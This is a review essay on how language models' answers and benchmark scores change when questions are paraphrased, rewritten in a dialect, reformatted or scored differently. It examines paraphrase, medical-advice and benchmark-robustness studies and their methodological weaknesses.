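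| Model | Original accuracy | Consistency | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 60.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% | 56.2% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% | 58.8% |
| Most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% | 23.2% |

The last row shows a program that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact. It is perfectly consistent, and its strict accuracy is higher than that of either RoBERTa model. BERT-large gave the right answer to at least one wording for about two-thirds of the facts, but for more than half of those it got another wording wrong. Some of its right answers were probably lucky guesses.

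Consistency also varied widely with the kind of fact. For BERT-large it was 92% for capital cities but 44% for ownership. Elazar and colleagues call their patterns "quasi-paraphrases" because some pairs are only roughly equivalent, such as "was born in" and "is native to". Loose equivalence doesn't explain all of the errors, though. For Adriaan Pauw, who was born in Amsterdam, BERT-large answered Amsterdam with the first pattern and Madagascar with the second. Even among patterns that had the same key words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense and word order, consistency was 78.7%.

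### Changes that shouldn't affect the answer

ParaRel requires a list of facts, but a researcher can also test a model without knowing any correct answers, by making a change that shouldn't affect the answer and counting how often the answer changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls this an invariance test. It is one of three kinds of test in CheckList, the paper's toolkit for finding faults in language software.

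They applied it to programs that label airline tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Three were commercial services, and two were research models trained on film reviews. A case counted as a failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

| Change | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one neutral word for another | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
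| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Add a random link or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |

The researchers published a selection of tests with high failure rates, so these figures don't estimate how often the services failed in general. Most of the changes also aren't paraphrases. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" changes what a tweet is about, but not whether it is positive or negative.

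Other tests used BERT and RoBERTa models trained to judge whether two questions ask the same thing. Both were about 91% accurate on the standard test. But when the second question was a simple rewording of the first, such as the same question with "Do you think" added at the start, BERT wrongly judged the two to be different 69% of the time and RoBERTa 25%. On pairs such as "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", BERT failed 65.8% of the time and RoBERTa 98.6%. A researcher who used these models to check paraphrases would have rejected many good ones.

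The failure rates above are weak evidence about current language models, which differ greatly from the older ones. BERT-large has about 340 million parameters, and developers trained a separate copy for each task. Current chatbots are far larger, handle many tasks without separate training, and can work through a problem in writing before they answer. They also write free-form answers, while the older models picked a phrase from a passage or a word from a list. Researchers still use the same kinds of test.

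### Problems rewritten in another dialect

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots on problems rewritten in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with around 33 million speakers. To build their dataset, ReDial, they hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems from seven public tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that no essential information was missing. The table shows the share of problems that some of the models solved when the researchers ran them in late 2024.

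| Model | Instruction | Standard English | AAVE | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | None | 89.2% | 86.6% | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 86.5% | 81.0% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | None | 83.2% | 71.6% | −11.6 |
| GPT-4o | Think step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | −4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 66.3% | 59.9% | −6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 48.9% | 48.0% | −0.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | None | 38.8% | 27.4% | −11.4 |

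The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o solved 141 fewer problems in AAVE, and 113 of those were among the 240 planning problems, which ask how long a set of tasks will take if some can run at the same time. When told to think step by step, it solved only 24 fewer planning problems. The dialect may therefore have affected whether GPT-4o worked through a problem, as well as how well it understood it. That would fit the small drop for o1-preview, which always reasons before answering.

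The dialect's unfamiliarity can't fully explain the models' lower scores on the AAVE versions. Lin and colleagues measured unfamiliarity with perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 9.4 for the Standard English problems and 17.5 for the AAVE versions. The researchers then added typing errors to the Standard English problems until their perplexity was just as high, and the two larger models in this test still did worse on the AAVE versions. Inserting features of the dialect by fixed rules also lowered scores less than the human rewriting did. Telling the models to translate a problem into Standard English first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

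Two other explanations are harder to rule out. The original problems had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training, and any thorough rewording would remove that advantage. Having people reword the same problems in Standard English would show how much of the drop is due to the dialect. The rewriting may also have made some problems less precise. One programming task gave the required function name in a casual aside ("you gon' write a python function, python_function"), and GPT-4o didn't take it as an instruction to use that name. A human programmer might also have been unsure. Only one person reworded each problem, so one writer's habits could affect many items.

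### Patients' messages in a different style

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that shouldn't affect their treatment. The messages came from 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. The researchers gave the messages to four models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource.

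They ran every message three times and compared how often each alteration changed the advice with how often the advice changed when they reran the original. The figures below are increases over that second rate, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Alteration | Changed advice on managing at home | Changed advice on seeing a clinician | Wrong changes to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
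| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The last column shows the number of patients for whom the models' advice changed from seeking care, which clinicians judged correct, to managing at home. Overall accuracy stayed the same, so other changes in the advice presumably corrected a similar number of mistakes.

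Llama-3-8B wrote the dramatic and uncertain versions, and simple rules produced the others, so none of them are rewordings by patients. The results for typing errors and extra spaces are the easiest to interpret, because those changes add nothing to what the patient says. Changes of tone may affect the content. The dramatic versions were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and a patient who says they "might have" a fever gives weaker evidence of one than a patient who says they have a fever. A doctor might reasonably respond differently to such changes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) is designed to check this by comparing how clinicians and models respond to altered patient texts.

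Gourabathina and colleagues also tested 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, in four formats that included simulated conversations. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, and by 5 to 9 points for every alteration in every format. Oddly, swapping the patient's gender, adding spaces and removing capitals all lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, so the drops may share a cause. One candidate is contamination, since a model that has memorized the exact text of an exam question could lose that advantage however the text is changed.

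### Members of the public describing symptoms

People who consult a chatbot have to decide for themselves what to mention, whereas in the studies so far someone altered a finished text. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Each person read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, chose a response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be involved. Three groups talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. Each group produced 600 responses.

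The models named a relevant condition 90.8% to 99.2% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but only 65.7% to 73.2% of the time in conversations with participants. The participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the control group. They chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

The performance loss therefore occurred in two steps. In the second, people saw relevant conditions but left them out of their answers, which has nothing to do with how the model handled their wording. Wording could have contributed to the first step, but so could missing facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and in 7 of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. One person who was supposed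 to have gallstones didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two conversations in the trial concerned a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and a sudden, severe headache is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. The messages were therefore not paraphrases, although Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency between very similar messages. GPT-4o should arguably have asked the first person how the headache began. The difference in advice could also be partly due to chance, and sending each message several times would have shown whether it was.

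The trial can't isolate the effect of wording, because participants' messages differed from the scenarios in content, order and length as well as in phrasing. A follow-up could add the missing facts to the participants' messages without changing the rest of the wording. If the models then did as well as they had with the full scenarios, the missing facts would explain most of the first drop in performance.

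Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients did not reproduce whatever makes real users' messages difficult. They did better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results varied less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario did not predict how often people would.

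### What people type into chatbots

Chat logs contain questions that people asked for their own purposes. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, is a widely used source. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), which also studies how users phrase their requests, describes it as a million conversations collected with users' consent between April 2023 and May 2024. Later versions are larger.

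Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, searched about 1.77 million opening messages in English from WildChat and two similar collections, and found 16,447 that asked for advice or a recommendation. They used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to record features such as how specific the request was, how many alternatives it named and how much the user said about their own situation. They then used a statistical analysis to sort the messages into six styles with blurred boundaries. The styles were largely independent of topic, so a benchmark that covers many topics could still miss some of the ways people ask.

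About a sixth of the messages in the largest collection shared a style that was long but contained little useful information. The models gave these messages shorter and vaguer replies than others and didn't ask what the user wanted. Another style was just as unspecific but led the models to ask clarifying questions. The difference held within every group of topics and among messages of similar length, and two people who labelled the messages independently also found it.

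The link between phrasing and replies is only an association, since people who write in different styles probably also want different things, and the logs don't record what each user had in mind. The same language model measured both the messages and the replies, so a bias in its judgments could affect both, although the human check reduces this concern. Most importantly, a vague request for a laptop isn't a paraphrase of one that specifies the price, memory and screen size. A vaguer answer may be the best one available, though asking the user for details would often be better.

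Logs can also supply realistic questions for a controlled test. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) took 270 requests for security and privacy advice from WildChat and ran each of them ten times on five models. The researchers collected new replies because the logged ones came from outdated models. This measures how much the advice varies when the wording stays the same. Running human paraphrases of the same requests would show how much more it varies when the wording changes.

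## Benchmark questions reworded by machine

Paying people to reword questions is expensive. A language model can reword tens of thousands of benchmark questions, which lets researchers retest many models at once. But that is too many paraphrases to check by hand, so when a tested model gets a reworded question wrong, it is harder to tell whether the model made a mistake or the paraphrase was faulty.

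### Six wordings of 53,000 questions

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (September 2025) evaluates 34 models, nearly all released in 2024 or earlier, on 52,935 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. The best known is MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects. Three others contain science questions, RACE comes from English reading exams, and HellaSwag asks which sentence best continues a short passage. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question and left the four answer options unchanged. Each model then answered the original question and its five paraphrases, without reasoning first.

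On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. It gave three different answers for 1.6% to 4.8% of questions, and chose all four options for fewer than 1%. These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another. They also average over many weak models, since mean accuracy on MMLU was only 53%. Several of the strongest models were much more consistent.

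To test whether the original wording was easier, the researchers assembled 1,000 versions of each benchmark, picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. They then checked whether a model's original score fell within the middle half of its 1,000 scores. On MMLU, the original score was above this range for 28 models, within it for five and below it for one. If the original wording were no easier than the others, only eight or nine models should have scored above the range.

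The original wording therefore seems to be easier for most models, but the count of 28 doesn't show how much easier. Each version has about 14,000 questions, so differences between wordings largely average out. If a fifth of the questions drew a mixture of right and wrong answers, the middle half of the scores would span only about 0.2 percentage points, and a model's score on the original wording could be above that range even if rewording lowered its score only trivially.

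The ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation was above 0.9 on every benchmark. The 34 models form 561 pairs, so fewer than about 28 pairs changed order. However, the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a loss of a few points can't reorder models that are so far apart.

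The researchers left manual checks of the paraphrases to later work. They argue that the paraphrases kept their meaning because the number of different answers rose steadily as they added more of them. But that number can never fall when another wording is added, so it would have risen with faulty paraphrases too. Their instructions to GPT-4o mini also made some faults more likely. They told the model to avoid negations, which is difficult when a question asks which option is *not* true. They also told it to complete any sentence fragments, but in HellaSwag the answer options are supposed to complete the passage.

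### Synonyms and word order

Some kinds of rewording may lower models' scores more than others. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of changing words and changing word order on 23 models. The newest models date from 2025 and include GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama-3.3-70B made one version of each benchmark by replacing words with synonyms. For the other version, a grammar program identified the parts of each sentence, and a rule selected a permitted change, such as from active to passive. Llama then wrote the new sentence, keeping the same words where possible.

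| Benchmark | Measure | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, in points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (1,000 questions) | F1, in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

AMEGA consists of 135 open-ended questions about clinical cases, and a language model marks the answers against a list of criteria. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on sentence structure.

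The example they print suggests another explanation for the large loss on MMLU. The question describes the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and asks which approach expresses it. In the synonym version, Llama changed the answer options as well:

| Original option | Synonym version |
|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
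| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs (correct) | Ladder of necessities |

"Goal-setting", "expectancy-value" and Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" are names of established theories. Llama replaced them despite instructions to keep technical terms. Someone who knows the subject could probably work out what "Ladder of necessities" refers to, but the question now also tests whether they can decode a made-up name. This is meaning drift, even though each new word is close to the old one.

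The word-order version of the same question leaves all four options unchanged, since a short noun phrase has no clause to rearrange. The gap between 7.72 and 1.64 points may therefore come partly from changing the options rather than from a difference between vocabulary and grammar. The grammatical rules also don't apply to every sentence, so some questions may have changed little or not at all in the word-order version.

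Drift in meaning could account for the whole 7.7-point loss if it reduced the models to guessing on roughly 18% of the questions. The 23 models averaged 67% on the original MMLU questions, so guessing among four options would lower their average score on an affected question by 42 points. If a renamed term only halves a model's advantage over guessing, about 36% of the questions would have to be affected. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewordings, so the real share is unknown. The 7.7-point figure probably overstates the effect of faithful synonyms.

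The result for SQuAD is consistent with this. Llama had to leave the words of the correct answer unchanged in the passage, and substituting synonyms lowered the score by only 0.7 points more than changing the word order did.

Rankings on MMLU again hardly moved, with a tau of 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for word order. They were less stable on SQuAD and AMEGA, where tau was between 0.87 and 0.93. GPT-OSS-120b, for example, rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD when the word order changed. Many of the scores on these benchmarks are close together. On AMEGA, 15 of the 23 models scored between 34 and 40 out of 50, so small changes in score are enough to change their order.

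### Checks that miss a change of meaning

Automatic filters can also miss changes in meaning. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two small models from 2024 reword science questions for each other. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on 300 easier questions and from 89% to 83% on 299 harder ones. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 84% to 74% on the easier questions and from 75% to 69% on the harder ones.

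A paraphrase passed the filters if it wasn't empty, differed from the original and was at least 60% as long. The filters did not test whether the meaning was preserved, and Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had added or left out information. A loss of six points on 300 questions is 18 answers, so a modest number of faulty paraphrases could account for much of it. Mistral's larger loss on the easier questions may also reflect the quality of Qwen's paraphrases, because neither model answered questions that it had reworded itself.

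Using a language model as a judge is better than checking length, but it isn't dependable either. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool from IBM that makes 68 kinds of small edit to a text. Llama-3.3-70B judged whether the edits kept the meaning. It accepted all changes to layout but only 74% of word-level edits, which include synonyms, typing errors and dropped words. It was also too lenient at times, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", although a question with that opening is unlikely to ask for the city's name.

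Faghih and colleagues took more care than the other large studies. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following a random hint such as "reorder the clauses" or adopting a tone such as formal or casual. The researchers discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two versions asked the same thing, and a separate model checked that each version implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs to test these filters:

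| Benchmark | Content | Pairs reviewed | Agreement with the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 380 | 92.4% |
| MATH-500 | Harder mathematics | 180 | 94.6% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 460 | 96.9% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 232 | 98.0% |

GSM8K questions had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of these were faulty, independently of each other, about half of the questions would have at least one paraphrase with a different meaning. That could make strict accuracy on GSM8K much too low.

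Faulty paraphrases may also explain why every model lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy on GSM8K, whether it started at 63% or 96%. Rewording should affect a strong model less than a weak one, but both lose a correct answer when the paraphrase is faulty. Taking the majority answer over all the wordings removed most of the loss for strong models. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points on average but only 0.4 by majority, because one or two bad wordings don't change the majority answer. A majority would also hide isolated mistakes by the model, though a stronger model should make fewer of them.

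In a stricter version of the GSM8K test, Faghih and colleagues kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, and human agreement rose to about 97.7%. They counted how often each model's majority result differed from its original result. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the rate hardly changed (17.7% before and 18.8% after). For GPT-4.1 it fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and for GPT-4.1-mini from 2.7% to 1.4%. These reductions are only about a dozen questions each, but they suggest that meaning drift caused a good part of the strongest models' apparent instability.

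### Gains and losses that cancel out

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, which were both released in 2025. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Across the four benchmarks, average accuracy on the reworded questions was usually within five points of accuracy on the originals, and the largest drop was 7.3 points.

Many individual answers changed even when total scores barely did. GPT-4.1 answered about 398 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording. When the researchers took its majority answer across wordings, it got about 45 of these wrong and 46 others right. Its score rose by only 0.1 points, although correctness had changed on nearly 9% of the questions. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words in science questions barely affected any model's overall accuracy but changed about 50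 of each model's answers.

Faghih and colleagues also stress that rewording changed the correctness label on up to 23% of questions. The highest rate was for Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, even though its score by majority equalled its original score. Answers on this benchmark can be labelled right, wrong or "not attempted". The published rates imply that about 22 of the 385 questions changed from right to one of the other two labels and about 22 changed the other way, so correctness changed on 11% of questions. On the other 12%, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

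MATH-500 answers are graded only as right or wrong. Rewording the questions changed the grade of 23% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers. Across 129 questions, the model lost about 18 correct answers and gained 12, so its score fell by 4.7 points. Qwen3-0.6B is a very small model. GPT-4.1's grade changed for 4.9% of its answers on the same benchmark.

The next table shows the accuracy measures for TruthfulQA, where people found the fewest faulty paraphrases.

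| Model | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 37.4% |

GPT-4.1 answered 58.5% of questions correctly in every wording, and for 14.3% it gave a wrong answer or no answer in every wording. On the remaining 27.2%, results were mixed, with about 56% of the wordings answered correctly. If every wording of every question had an independent 73.7% chance of a correct answer, GPT-4.1 would get all nine wordings right for only 6% of questions. Its sensitivity to wording is therefore concentrated in about a quarter of the questions.

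Some of the shortfall in strict accuracy comes from declined answers rather than false statements. GPT-4o declined to answer 31% of the original questions, and a question counts against strict accuracy even if the model answers it correctly eight times and declines once. For some uses, declining is far less serious than giving a wrong answer.

### Model size

Kostić and colleagues report that larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced words in the questions, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and accuracy loss. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less (correlations of −0.47 and −0.67).

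The MMLU result is at least partly due to measuring the loss in points. A model that is only guessing should score about the same after the rewording, and the smallest in the study, Gemma-3-270M, scored 13.3% and gained 0.3 points. A fairer comparison divides each model's loss by how far its original score exceeded the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test.

| Model | Original MMLU accuracy | Points lost to synonyms | Loss as a share of accuracy above guessing |
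|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

In all three families, the larger model lost a smaller share of its score, though the difference was modest. These results don't support the idea that larger size makes a model more fragile. If rewording changed the meaning of some questions, that would also cause strong models to lose more points, since they would have answered more of those questions correctly in their original form.

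*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* compares consistency with accuracy, separately for small and large models. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent, with a correlation of −0.51. The researchers found this puzzling. In their accuracy table, six small models have almost identical scores on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. A model that always chose the same option number would get similar scores and be perfectly consistent. The negative correlation may therefore be largely due to a few models whose answers hardly depended on the questions.

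Among the larger models, the correlation was 0.79 in the other direction. This group contains only eight or nine models, and a model that answers 94% of questions correctly has little room to change its answers.

The six Qwen3 models that Faghih and colleagues tested allow a cleaner comparison of sizes because they share a developer and a generation. On GSM8K, the smallest model lost 16.0% of its originally correct answers when the researchers took the majority over all wordings. The 1.7B model lost 7.9%, and the four models from 4B to 32B lost between 2.5% and 3.5%, so most of the benefit of size came by 4B. SimpleQA showed no clear trend with size, and none of the six models got more than 5% of the original questions right.

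### Reasoning before answering

Qwen3 models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, or skip it, and Faghih and colleagues ran them both ways. "Mismatch" below is the share of questions on which the label (right, wrong or not attempted) for the original wording differed from the majority label.

| Qwen3 size | TruthfulQA accuracy, without reasoning | With | TruthfulQA mismatch, without reasoning | With | SimpleQA mismatch, without reasoning | With |
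|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 20.4% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
| 1.7B | 16.9% | 53.1% | 23.1% | 17.7% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4B | 35.7% | 67.5% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8B | 47.4% | 72.9% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14B | 62.6% | 76.1% | 11.7% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32B | 65.2% | 81.8% | 13.7% | 9.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Reasoning made models of every size more stable on TruthfulQA, and nearly all of them far more accurate, but it made the three largest models less stable on SimpleQA. This may be because reasoning helps a model notice that a question rests on a misconception but can't supply an obscure fact the model never learned. Since these models got so few SimpleQA questions right, most of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

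The two conditions don't cover exactly the same questions. The TruthfulQA results include 226 to 293 questions with reasoning and 343 to 388 without it, so some of the improvement could come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

Older models seem to have benefited less. In a side experiment, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* had its models reason through each question five times and take the majority answer. Only some models could do this reliably, and their accuracy typically rose by less than three points, while their consistency across wordings fell by about 7%.

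Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, also credit reasoning and how developers train models to behave. They asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases, and allowed only the answers "Yes", "No" and "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent but disagreed with the other models more often.

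Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that these design choices matter more than size alone. The five models they tested come from five developers and differ in too many ways to establish this, but the results do show that a large model isn't necessarily stable. Stability also means something different for opinions, which have no correct answer.

### Small effects in 2026 models

Some recent tests have found very little sensitivity to wording. In *SecJev*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models, built on the 2026 Qwen3.5 generation, to make security decisions, such as whether network traffic comes from an attack. The models receive some evidence, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer rather than writing text. The researchers reworded 1,400 questions once each, 100 from each of 14 tasks.

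| Model size | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 88.64% | 87.79% | 95.36% |
| 2B | 90.79% | 89.86% | 96.57% |
| 4B | 91.64% | 91.14% | 98.36% |
| 9B | 90.71% | 90.64% | 96.43% |

The largest drop was less than one point. Even in that case, the 9B model corrected almost as many old errors (24) as it made new ones (25). Its score fell from 95% to 89% on one network-traffic task and rose from 88% to 95% on another.

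The effect may be small because the test reworded only the question and kept the evidence, any rules the model had to apply and the order of the information the same. The models had also trained on the same 14 tasks, so they could probably infer the question from the evidence alone. Wording mattered more where the task was hard. The 9B model was only about 69% accurate at detecting falsified messages between vehicles, and it gave the same answer to both wordings just 77% of the time on that task. This fits the expectation that rewording mainly changes answers about which a model was already uncertain.

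*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) tested the effect of paraphrasing a model's own earlier judgments while leaving the final question unchanged. Two models judged the risks to an animal or person and to an object, then chose which to deal with first. After the paraphrasing, the share of choices that favoured the side facing greater harm fell from 39.8% to 38.8% for Qwen3.5-27B, a difference of four answers out of 384, and from 97.1% to 91.4% for dots3-note-prev. Removing the judgments altogether lowered dots3-note-prev's share to 81.5%, so rewording them had more than a third of the effect of removing them.

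The same paper includes newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but ran this paraphrase test only on the two models above. The large benchmark figures in the other studies come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they may overstate how much wording affects the strongest models of late 2026. Testing those models also requires comparing paraphrases with exact repeats of the prompt. Given each prompt four times, GPT-5.6 Sol made conflicting choices on about 8% of prompts, and MiniMax M3, another 2026 model, did so on 75%.

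## Checks on scoring, chance and irrelevant text

A model's answer to a reworded question may be marked wrong for reasons other than the rewording. The scoring program may have marked a right answer wrong, or the model's answer may have been unstable enough to change anyway. Adding nonsense to a question can also change the answer, so some changes may have little to do with how the question is phrased.

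### Large effects from small changes of layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that formatting alone could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by 76 percentage points, the most quoted figure on this subject. They kept the questions and instructions the same and varied the prompt template, for example by writing "PASSAGE" instead of "Passage" or replacing a colon with a dash.

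They ran 53 tasks with ten random templates each. The spread in accuracy between the best and worst templates had a median of 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, they searched 320 templates and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The template also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one template, the other led by at least two points with a different template 14% of the time. But a spread, like the worst score in the study by Cao and colleagues, grows as researchers try more variants. Going from 10 to 20 templates would add at least five points to the spread for about 17% of tasks.

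In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction instead of the layout. Their main tests covered 25 tasks, with an average of at least 175 instructions per task, written by machine and checked by people. Falcon-7B, for example, succeeded 81% of the time when told to write a word that does not "contain" a given letter, but 19% when the instruction used "have".

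On 15 of the 25 tasks, they found two instructions that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Chance could explain some of these reversals. Each task has more than 15,000 pairs of instructions, and they tested each instruction on only 100 questions, so models with similar scores would sometimes swap places. Agreement across all the instructions, again measured by Kendall's W, is more informative. It was 0.27 to 0.54 on simple word puzzles and 0.63 to 0.87 on a harder set of tasks. With this many instructions, random rankings would give nearly 0.

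### Right answers that the scoring misses

Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. Ranking picks the most probable of the allowed options, and exact matching checks whether the model's text begins with the correct answer. Exact matching gave median spreads of 12 to 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy under exact matching also correlated, at 0.64 to 0.96, with the share of outputs that matched any allowed option, right or wrong. Many of the bad templates therefore seem to have made models write something that the program couldn't recognise as an answer.

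In one of their examples, the task was to sort passages by type of stereotype, and the scoring method determined which version of the prompt scored higher. Under ranking, accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Under exact matching, it was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them. If the colons simply made the task harder to understand, they should have lowered both scores.

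Hua and colleagues tested the scoring explanation on seven models and six benchmarks, with 12 templates per benchmark. They scored the open models' multiple-choice answers by the likelihood of each option, then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each written answer and compare it with the key. With likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates on ARC-Challenge's science questions, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini judged the answers, Gemma's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Some templates ask for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]", and some number the options instead of lettering them. A likelihood score can be inaccurate if the text it checks isn't how the model would naturally begin its reply.

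The table shows the average correlation between model rankings under different templates, where 1 means perfect agreement. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, original scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Model that people checked | Questions right in all 12 templates or wrong in all 12 |
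|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
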